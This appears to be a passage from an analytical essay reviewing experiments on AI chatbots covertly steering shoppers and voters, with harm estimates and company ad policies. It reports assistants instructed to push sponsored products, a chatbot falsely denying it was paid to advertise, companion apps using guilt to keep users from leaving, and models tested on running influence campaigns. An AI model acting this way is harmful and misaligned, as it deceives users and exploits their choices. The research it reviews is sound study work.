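Werner, Soraperra and colleagues reached a similar result two years earlier, with an older model and a simpler choice, in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024). In January 2024 they asked 528 people in the UK to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, after ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant. The assistant secretly favoured one novel for some participants and the other for the rest. Its instructions were to stress the favoured book's strengths and play down its weaknesses, without lying.

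One participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels most. The assistant acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky, fit those tastes. But it had instructions to sell *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, so it recommended that instead, saying "it's always exciting to venture outside our usual genres". The participant agreed that they liked trying new things, and the assistant cited their "adventurous spirit" as a further reason to choose the book.

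About 36% of participants would have picked the other novel if the assistant had favoured it. The experiment compared an assistant favouring one novel with an assistant favouring the other, without a neutral group. If both had equal influence, each changed the choices of about 18 people in 100, so the effect is smaller than a direct comparison with the 39 points in the e-book experiment suggests. The purchase was also hypothetical.

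Here 61% of people noticed the steering, compared with 22% in the e-book experiment. But Werner and colleagues had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and offered a chance of a £2 bonus for correctly saying whether it had tried to influence them and towards which book. Even so, 39% missed it. Those who noticed were still more likely to choose the favoured novel, though the effect seemed somewhat stronger among those who hadn't noticed. Noticing a sales pitch evidently doesn't cancel its effect, perhaps because the arguments for the book still sound good.

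### Steering towards worse products

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied choices in which some options were harmful. They gave 233 people three imaginary situations each, either purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a clothes shop) or emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Each purchase came with a description of the buyer's needs and budget, and with four unbranded options. One suited the buyer, and the others were a suspicious bargain available only by pre-order, a product over budget with more features than the buyer needed, and a cheap product whose subscription would cost more in the end.

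Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with a GPT-4o assistant, and rated the options again. One version tried to help. Another had a hidden aim and earned 100 points for selling one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

In the purchasing decisions, people moved to a bad option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version of the assistant. For the helpful assistant, Sabour and colleagues give two figures, 35.8% in their abstract and 28.3% in their results, so the hidden aim added between 24 and 34 points. It also removed most of the benefit of asking for advice, since people moved to the suitable product in 31.7% of cases with the helpful assistant but in only about 5% with the manipulative ones.

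The list of tactics made no difference to how often people moved to a bad option. But 28.9% of participants in the purchase group mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the goal. Most people found both versions helpful. Even with the list, the assistant mainly relied on pleasant feelings, diversion and excuses. Only about 4% of its replies about purchases used made-up information, and 3% used urgency. As with the e-books, giving the chatbots a goal was enough for them to steer people's choices, mostly without lying.

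Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation in financial decisions than in emotional ones, because participants moved to bad options more often when making purchases. But purchases also had the higher rate with the helpful assistant. In the emotional situations, giving the assistant a hidden aim raised the rate from 12.8% to about 42%. That increase of 29 points is within the range of increases for purchases, so the experiment gives little reason to think that financial decisions are easier to manipulate.

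The study is also small, with about 39 people in each combination of subject and assistant, and they were judging products for an imaginary buyer. People spending their own money may examine a bargain with no reviews more carefully. But the researchers excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

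People also use chatbots for tasks unrelated to shopping. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality, and asked them to use it for jobs such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Software identified the topic, profiled the user from their messages and randomly picked one of ten products for that topic. The chatbot then worked the product into its answer. Some participants got no advertisements, some got unlabelled ones, and some got advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link, which about half of this last group did not notice.

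Products came up about eight times in an average conversation. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said it felt as if the chatbot "was just giving suggestions", and some took the links for sources that made the answer more credible. Among people whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o, those shown unlabelled advertisements rated its answers as more credible and helpful than those shown no advertisements did. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may be due to chance, but unlabelled advertisements do not seem to have put people off.

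Some of the advertising was deceptive. One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. Another asked for a cover letter for a teaching job, and the chatbot added a passage about making classroom materials with Canva, a design program. That advertisement would have reached an employer under the applicant's name. According to the researchers' account in Fast Company Middle East, the chatbot recommended a particular calorie-counting app to people who wanted a diet and exercise plan, and presented the recommendation as impartial advice.

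In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026), Tang and Shin warn that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising that manipulates people. Their experiment gives better evidence that the advertising can be covert than that it influences people. Twenty-seven participants asked the chatbot about an advertised product, and only seven clicked any link it gave them. Many participants said the chatbot had influenced them, for instance by persuading them to follow its meal plan, but this count includes the group that saw no advertisements. Nobody had to choose or buy anything, so the study cannot show whether the advertisements increased sales.

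### What real conversations record

Outside the laboratory, the available evidence is mostly surveys and transcripts. A July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults by Semrush and Exploding Topics found that 57.5% of people who use AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share had decided against a purchase because of one. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, points out that such figures reveal little about any single conversation. If q is the chance that one conversation leads to a purchase, a person who has had m conversations has a 1 − (1 − q)^m chance of at least one purchase, provided that the conversations are independent. Someone who buys after one conversation in four has a 58% chance of at least one purchase after three conversations. Someone who buys after one in fifty has a 57%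 chance after 42. The survey result would look the same, although the first person's purchases depend on chatbots far more.

Tannenbaum looked for better evidence in real transcripts from the database of his company, Aiso, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers. He took 317 conversations and found 67 in which a person wanted help with a purchase. They date from April 2023 to July 2025, and more than half concerned hotels and other lodging. The assistant suggested options, places to buy or a preference in 52 of the 67.

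The conversations almost never show what the person did next. Users wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 of the 67 conversations, and in their 47 messages none of them reported buying anything, promised to buy or gave up the idea. One user rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. The conversion rate could still be above zero, because people can read an answer, close the window and book on another website. The sample is also too small and selective to represent shoppers in general, and a single AI assistant labelled the conversations without a human check.

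Even a full record would also leave out the instructions behind the assistant's advice. In one of the conversations, the assistant steered a traveller away from a hotel outside Rome and suggested looking in the city. An honest adviser might do the same for someone who wants to be near the centre, and so might a chatbot whose operator takes commission from city hotels. Salvi and colleagues could measure steering because they knew which books were sponsored and had a comparison group, but an outsider reading real conversations lacks both.

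### Keeping users from leaving

Chatbots can also influence people profitably without an advertiser paying for it. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summary described the product more favourably. A shop that displays such summaries could sell more without instructing the chatbot to favour any product.

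Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. They earn money from subscriptions, extra features and, in some cases, advertisements, so they usually gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. Unlike closing the window, a farewell gives the app advance notice that the user is about to leave.

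The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with an AI companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of them read every reply. Of the 1,000 replies from the five commercial apps, 37.4% used an emotional tactic to delay the user. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. A third of the replies that used a tactic suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth suggested that leaving would hurt the companion. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics.

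De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast suggests that commercial aims shape the replies. That is plausible, but Flourish also plays a wellness helper, whereas several of the other apps offer fictional characters. A possessive character may cling to the user because that suits the role. The audit cannot show whether any company planned the replies, though they could be manipulative either way on Klenk's account.

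A standard test could catch such behaviour before release. *DarkBench* (2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, for finding dark patterns in language models. Dark patterns are designs that push users into things they did not intend, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. The researchers acknowledge that their own views may have influenced their choice and definitions of patterns. They also warn that someone could use the benchmark to train a model to be more manipulative. Any test of this kind has both problems, because someone must decide which tactics to list, and the list can then be used to teach them.

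De Freitas and colleagues tested the farewells by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and people could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. After the polite farewell, they stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four replies held people for between 42 and 63 seconds. The researchers describe the largest increase as up to 14 times, but in absolute terms it was only about 80 extra seconds.

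People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and the possessive replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go and 43% were polite about it, as though leaving abruptly would be rude. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the curiosity message worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it does not depend on a long attachment.

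These farewells meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation more clearly than most of the sales talk in the shopping experiments, because they use guilt or a withheld secret to change a person's mind after they have decided to leave. The measured harm is small, though, at an extra minute and a half in a paid study. The experiment did not follow anyone over weeks of use, when repeated delays might add up or people might learn to ignore the farewells. The farewells also don't ask for a purchase, so they fit poorly with a definition of commercial content based on transactions, although the app profits from the extra time.

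Companies might drop these tactics if customers punished them for it, so De Freitas and colleagues tested whether customers would. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange that ended in one of the farewells and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. After the promise of one more thing, the tactic that held users longest, it was 43, no worse than after the neutral goodbye. People rated that message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit, complain to others or want the company sued.

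## What one model did when tested on policy, finance and health

The experiments on voters and on shoppers used different chatbots, subjects and comparison groups. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues came closer to a common test by trying one Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, personal finance and health with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The chatbot's advantage over reading material that argued for the same side was largest in finance, smaller in public policy and smallest in health. Choosing a fund and choosing a supplement both resemble commercial decisions, yet the result for politics fell between them.

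### Three tasks

Each person first rated their view from 0 to 100, then learned more about the subject in one of three ways, chosen at random. Some talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal but no list of tactics, and was told not to invent facts or deceive. The control group turned over on-screen cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and had two chances to act on it.

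In the policy task, people considered a question from their own country, such as work requirements for Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) or a national minimum wage in India. They could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, $3 in the US, to a campaign group. The group was fictitious, but people learned this only at the end.

People in the finance task believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund of the world's 500 largest companies and a volatile fund of young technology firms. They could then ask to see a professional adviser about doing the same with their own savings, and stake an extra $1 on their split. The stake would supposedly double, hold its value or halve in a replay of past market data, but no replay took place.

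The health task offered two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked fast but had a drawback, like the sleep tablet that leaves 30% of its users groggy, and the other was gentle but slower. People could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial lasting three to seven days.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards counted as having switched if they crossed the midpoint. Someone who began on the same side, or in the middle, counted as having a stronger belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, an investor who started with 60% in the steady fund had to reach 80%.

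### What changed

The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards. In each cell, the first figure is for the chatbot instructed to manipulate and the second is for the chatbot with only a hidden goal.

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 3.44 / 3.05 | 2.10 / 1.83 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Held their belief more strongly | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.46 / 1.39 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
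| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, 65% of people switched funds after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 35% after reading the cards. In public policy, about 49% switched sides, compared with 31%. In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference (50% compared with 58%).

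Actions changed less than beliefs. In policy, the manipulative chatbot raised the share who agreed to sign a petition from 33.6% to 40.3%, but its effect on donations could be due to chance. In finance, it raised the share who staked their dollar from 52.1% to 62.3%, while requests for an adviser barely changed. In health, neither action changed measurably.

The actions also meant different things in each task. Signing a petition endorses a position, but asking to see a health adviser about a tablet may be a sign of doubt. People who staked the dollar could lose 50 cents or gain a dollar, which was an attractive bet on almost any strategy, whereas a donation or a supplement trial always cost money. That probably explains why half of the card readers staked their dollar and only about one in ten donated or bought a trial. The manipulative chatbot raised the share of people who staked by 10.3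 percentage points and the share who donated by only 2.6, but both are relative increases of about a fifth.

The pooled results also hide large differences between the three countries. Indian participants differed from American or British ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, they were more willing to act and to give up money, although fewer of them came to hold their belief more strongly. A ranking of policy, finance and health based on all participants may therefore not hold in a particular country.

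### Manipulative tactics and success

Another AI model checked every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for the eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on an outside group and appeals to guilt. In conversations that Akbulut and colleagues simulated, with a second model playing the participant, the chatbot used a cue in 1.9% of replies when its task was to help the participant decide, and in 22.3% when it had a side to argue for.

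These counts are rough. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of borderline replies it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed some of the disputed replies agreed with the model more than with the lay raters, but they did not often agree with either.

The chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the one with a hidden goal, but on policy it won over about 49% of its opponents, compared with 46%, a difference that could be chance. People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because a chatbot may resort to fear when it is losing the argument.

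An earlier test with 610 people in the UK, published in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Neither model came near the level that would prompt closer examination under the company's safety rules.

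Manipulative tactics seem to have mattered more in health than in finance or policy. In health, the manipulative chatbot got 55% of people to switch and the chatbot with a hidden goal got 41%, a gap of 14 points. The gap was about three points in finance and in policy. Health therefore ranks first by how much manipulation adds to ordinary one-sided advice, although it came last in the comparison with cards.

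But the gap may have another cause. In health, people found the hidden-goal chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, and rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its instructions. When the chatbot was given the list of tactics, its helpfulness rating in health rose to 3.2. The tactics may have worked partly by making the chatbot less dull, but the data are not enough to tell, because nobody counted manipulative cues in the health conversations.

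### The cards behind the ranking

Funds and supplements are both commercial products, but they did not produce similar results. This suggests that whether a topic is commercial tells one little about how far a chatbot can move people on it. However, every odds ratio in the study depends on how well the cards worked, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that the cards differed between topics.

The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" The finance cards gave the views of optimistic and pessimistic analysts, and the policy cards summarised arguments supposedly taken from search results. Enthusiastic customer reviews are a classic form of advertising, so in health the chatbot had to be more persuasive than an advertisement to beat the cards.

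The figures for people who came to hold their belief more strongly show how much this matters.

| Share who held their belief more strongly | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cards | 16.8% | 46.8% | 57.7% |
| After the manipulative chatbot | 49.1% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| Difference in percentage points | 32.2 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| Odds ratio | 4.76 | 1.46 | 1.04 |

The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, whether measured by the odds ratio or by the difference in percentage points. The order reverses when the measure is how many people ended up with a stronger belief after talking to it. If the finance chatbot had been compared with cards as effective as the health ones, its odds ratio would have been 0.71 (odds of 316/328 divided by odds of 315/231), and it would have appeared less effective than the cards. Petitions and requests for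 an adviser give a third order, with policy first.

Both of the first two measures are reasonable. The odds ratio compares a chatbot with one-sided reading material, which is useful for judging what AI adds to existing persuasion. The raw share counts everyone who moved in the direction the operator wanted, including those who would have done so anyway. The study couldn't separate those people from the ones who were persuaded, because every participant was exposed to some form of persuasion. The figure for the finance cards may be low because the cards were dull, or because people were reluctant to put nearly all their money in one fund.

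The share of people who switched sides allows a fairer comparison between finance and policy, because the cards worked about equally well in both. With the cards, 35% of people switched in finance and 31% in policy, a difference that could be chance. With the chatbot, 65% switched in finance and about 49% in policy, so weak cards do not explain finance's lead on this measure. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a benign reason, that a conversation lets people explore technical details a card cannot explain.

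Health's last place is less certain. The manipulative chatbot switched a larger share of people in health (55%) than in policy, but so did the cards (46%). By raw switching rates, finance and health, the two subjects that resemble shopping, both rank above policy. This gives some support to the view that the greater risk is commercial. The support is limited because the policies were real and the products were invented, so people may well have had opinions about Medicaid for years but could not have had any about these supplements.

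The tasks also only resembled commerce, since no company stood to profit from either fund or either supplement. Both options in each pair were reasonable, so a person who switched was not necessarily worse off. King (2026), announcing the results for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says they come from a controlled setting and "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

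### Comparing separate studies

If one team using one model cannot produce a stable ranking, a ranking built from separate political and commercial studies is much less reliable. A persuading chatbot raised the choice of sponsored e-books by 39 points, while chatbots moved Americans two to four points on a presidential candidate. This does not show that commerce is ten times as dangerous, because the two figures differ in at least three ways unrelated to the danger.

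A shift of a few points changes a person's choice only if they start near the midpoint. Readers choosing between two unfamiliar thrillers often do, while many voters choosing between two well-known candidates start far from it. A chatbot could be equally persuasive in both cases and still change many more purchases than votes. Some of the difference between commerce and politics may therefore come from how strongly people already hold their opinions. That also varies within politics, as the larger effect on the Massachusetts ballot proposal suggests. Google DeepMind plans to look into tests on deeply held personal beliefs, where King thinks people might be more open to influence. The voter experiments suggest the opposite, at least for beliefs about well-known politicians.

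The studies also measure different things. An attitude scale registers small shifts that may never affect what a person does, while a forced choice records even a slight change in preference as a complete switch. Salvi and colleagues used two measures on the same shoppers. The chatbot had a large effect on which book they picked, but no detectable effect on whether they kept it or took a dollar instead. The second measure alone would have suggested that AI has no commercial influence.

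Opinion is also a poor guide to action in political experiments. In one of two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations but signatures by 19.7 percentage points. In the other, across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on support had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05). How much people said they had learned from a conversation correlated strongly with the change in their support (0.87) but not with signing. If opinion is a poor guide to action on the same petition, a candidate's rating is an even poorer guide to how AI's influence on voters compares with its influence on people choosing a novel.

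Finally, the comparison groups differ. The e-book shoppers in the comparison group used a search page without persuasive content, the British political experiments compared persuasive conversations with no persuasion, and the control group in the DeepMind study read one-sided arguments. If Salvi and colleagues had shown their comparison group glowing reviews of the sponsored books, the chatbot's lead would presumably have been smaller. How people encounter the message also matters, as Velez and colleagues found with open and hidden arguments about a basic income.

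A fair comparison would give similar people choices they knew equally little about, such as two unfamiliar candidates for a local office and two unfamiliar brands of running shoe. Both choices would have to matter about equally to them. In each case, the same model would argue for one option with the same instructions, and a chatbot that described both options neutrally would serve as the control. None of the experiments described so far did this.

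## How measured effects turn into harm

An ideal experiment, with one model and equally unfamiliar choices in politics and commerce, would still measure only the share of people who act differently. To estimate harm, multiply that share by the reach and by the loss that remains:

harm = people reached × share moved × loss per person moved × (1 − share of the loss undone)

The formula counts only outcome harm. Anyone who thinks damage to a person's reasoning is bad in itself would drop the last two terms and count the people affected. By that measure, commercial content initially looks riskier, because people shop every week but vote only every few years.

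### A thousand shoppers

Suppose 1,000 people choose a product with the help of a chatbot like the persuading one in the e-book experiment. About 388 more of them would take a sponsored product than if they had used an ordinary search page. If each of the 388 gets a book worth $1 less to them than the one they would otherwise have picked, the total loss is $388. If the product is a loan that costs each of them $500 more than a suitable one, the total loss is $194,000. The chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases, but the loan does 500 times as much harm.

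Refunds reduce the larger figure only a little. Among persuaded e-book readers who had kept their book, about one in seven gave it up after learning about the sponsorship. Borrowers who never discover the steering have no reason to cancel, but even if one in seven borrowers cancelled and lost nothing, about $166,000 of the loss would remain.

People probably consider a loan more carefully than a thriller, so 388 changed decisions is likely an overestimate for the expensive product. With a tenth as many, the loss would be about $19,000, still 50 times the loss from the books.

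### A thousand voters

Changed votes affect who governs only if there are enough of them to change the winner. In an election with one million voters, a candidate who trails by 10,000 votes needs just over 5,000 of the leader's voters to switch sides to win. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, since the leader loses one and the trailing candidate gains one.

In the Canadian experiment, 1 in 11 people who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated vote to him. If a third of that effect lasted until polling day, about 3 in 100 would vote differently. In an election with a million voters, a candidate trailing by 10,000 votes would need about 5,000 people to switch from the leader, so the chatbot would have to talk to about 167,000 people, or one voter in six. A candidate trailing by 100,000 votes would need 1.7 million conversations, which is more than the number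 of voters, so the same chatbot could change the result of the closer election but not this one.

If the election result changes, everyone bears the loss. Suppose the new government's policies cost each resident $100 over its term. The total is $200 million, or about $40,000 for each of the 5,000 voters who switched, and most of it falls on people who never talked to the chatbot.

Nobody knows an election's margin in advance, so a comparison with the shoppers has to use the chance of changing the result. Suppose the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between a 100,000-vote win for one candidate and a 100,000-vote win for the other. If conversations with 1,000 voters switch 30 of them from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 60 votes. The chance that this decides the election is 60 in 200,000, or 3 in 10,000. Multiplying that by $200 million gives an expected loss of $60,000.

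| 1,000 people talk to a persuading chatbot | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Shoppers, $1 lost per changed purchase | $388 |
| Shoppers, $500 lost per changed purchase | $194,000 |
| Voters, uncertain race, $100 lost per resident | $60,000 |
| Voters, uncertain race, $1,000 lost per resident | $600,000 |
| Voters, race already decided | $0 |

If the political loss is $100 per resident, political and commercial harm are equal when steering costs each affected shopper about $155 over the government's term. This could be a single loss or $1 on each of 155 purchases for which they consult the chatbot, about three a month for four years. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often people shop with a chatbot and how expensive the products are.

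Competition lowers the expected loss from political manipulation more than from commercial manipulation. If both candidates run equally persuasive chatbots, most of the vote switches cancel out and the expected loss falls towards zero. The effects of rival sellers don't cancel out this way, because two shoppers steered to different bad loans both lose money.

The $100 figure also assumes that manipulation helped the worse candidate. We can reasonably judge a purchase by the buyer's own needs and budget, but voters disagree about which government would be bad, and some would call the changed result an improvement. People who think political manipulation is the greater risk can reply that citizens lose something even then, because someone else has chosen their government for them. That loss is real, but it has no obvious dollar value.

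### Who already reaches shoppers

AI companies have little trouble getting shoppers' attention, because shoppers come to them. According to figures that Salvi and colleagues cite, 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 among logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 31 August the ads ran in more than 40 countries, and tens of thousands of advertisers were buying them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports annualised ad revenue of $1 billion, meaning what a full year would bring at the current pace, and a ChatGPT audience of more than a billion people a week. In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised ad revenue was $3 billion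 after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) raises doubts about whether that pace will last.

Even $3 billion is only about $3 a year for each weekly user, and advertisers' spending is weak evidence that the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were writing on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. OpenAI's evidence includes an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but OpenAI chose that example, and some of those customers might have bought anyway.

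In October 2026, Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. In the US, sponsored results can now also appear when a user asks a follow-up question (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). A Google DeepMind job listing points to ads in the Gemini app based on users' conversations (Dosi, 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*). Elon Musk has announced advertising in Grok, the chatbot on X.

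ChatGPT's ads have enormous reach, but the share of people whose choices they change is unknown and may be small. OpenAI says that the ads are clearly labelled, stay separate from the answers and don't influence them. If so, they resemble the sponsored listings in the e-book experiment, which barely changed what people chose, more than the chatbot that argued for a sponsored book. Multiplying a billion users by the 38.8 points from that experiment would therefore greatly overstate the ads' effect.

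That share could grow. OpenAI's ad system uses the current conversation to pick an ad. In some countries, depending on the user's settings, it also draws on the rest of their ChatGPT use. The company also plans to explore letting businesses interact with people in "more native ways". A shop that runs its own assistant does not have to keep advertising out of the answers, and such an assistant would be much closer to the one Salvi and colleagues tested.

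### What the AI companies allow

AI companies restrict political persuasion more tightly than commercial persuasion. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, ban ads for or against candidates, parties, public policies and contested social causes, so an oil company could not advertise in ChatGPT against a carbon tax. The ban also covers public service announcements by governments. For commercial ads, the policies prohibit misleading claims and exclude some products, such as alcohol and gambling. But OpenAI may approve American advertisers, case by case, to promote dietary supplements, personal loans, mortgages and investment services.

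OpenAI also shows no ads when a user seems emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, is grieving, or is in serious financial hardship. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI relaxed its ad placement rules in April 2026, so conversations about medical, legal and financial advice no longer block ads by default. The maker of a sleep tablet could therefore seek approval to advertise beside a conversation about insomnia, unless OpenAI's software classed the conversation as a sensitive health matter.

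A political campaign has far fewer options. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, it may use ChatGPT for internal memos, research and drafts of a speech that a person will give. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign messages at scale, decide which voter should get which message, or run a public chatbot. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) bans deceptive political campaigns and spreading misleading voting information, but treats requests to create campaign content as legitimate. OpenAI's rule depends on purpose and scale, while Anthropic's depends mainly on whether the method is deceptive.

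These rules remove a campaign's easiest route to voters. A party can still train a freely available model to persuade and run it on its own computers, but it then has to find its own audience.

### Why campaigns struggle for attention

Felix Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the hard part of persuading people with AI is finding an audience. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot in experiments, but voters at home can ignore it, and few people seek out a conversation with a political party.

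Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found that AI had no effects on the scale of the "tech-enabled Armageddon" some commentators had predicted. They think politicians' willingness to lie mattered more than AI did. They also point out that voters have lasting loyalties and come across far more messages than they can attend to.

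Two studies of ordinary political advertising found small effects or none. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates. An eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only a small effect on who turned out. Both studies concern ads that people scroll past, so they are better evidence about reach than about what happens once a voter starts talking to a chatbot.

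The 2024 record is also weak evidence about later elections. The models were less persuasive then. An election also has no comparison group, so a half-point shift in a close race could go unnoticed. The record does count against the forecasts of upheaval.

Commercial advertising is little more effective than political persuasion in the research that Simon and Altay review. An analysis of more than 1,000 estimates found that raising an advertising budget by 1% typically raised sales by about 0.1%, and that the effect had shrunk over the decades. Someone who doubts that AI ads can swing elections because mass persuasion rarely works should also doubt that the ads in ChatGPT do much to change what people buy.

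Getting voters' attention is a bigger obstacle for campaigns than cost. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, switching the 5,000 voters in the regional example would cost $240,000 to $375,000. Campaigns could afford that, since US candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle. But chatbots save no more than about half the cost of traditional methods, because they don't make voters easier to reach. The estimate comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may be cheaper, but it doesn't account for any fading of the effect before polling day.

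Foreign influence operations also struggle to reach an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian group set up a fake research centre in Latin America and forged documents with ChatGPT, and governments had to deny some of its claims. The Iranian group invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under their names. Almost nobody seems to have read the group's AI-written comments on social media. ChatGPT made the Iranian material cheaper to produce, but the material travelled furthest when existing outlets carried it.

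AI may soon run more of such an operation by itself. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and carry out an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The test did not measure whether anyone would have paid attention to the campaign.

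A company that wanted to influence an election would have no trouble getting attention if people already used its assistant. Suppose half the million voters in the regional example use one assistant, and its owner secretly favours a candidate. In the eight-week trial of hidden persuasion about a basic income, the estimated shift was about one person in 100. Among 500,000 users that would be 5,000 votes, about the number needed to overturn a margin of 10,000. A tiny effect can therefore matter when the audience is very large, although the true shift in the trial may have been zero, it is probably harder to persuade people about a candidate than about an unfamiliar policy, and users might notice the bias.

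### What fraud adds

Fraud accounts for the clearest dollar losses from AI-assisted persuasion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. These losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint, compared with $20,700 across all complaints. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint.

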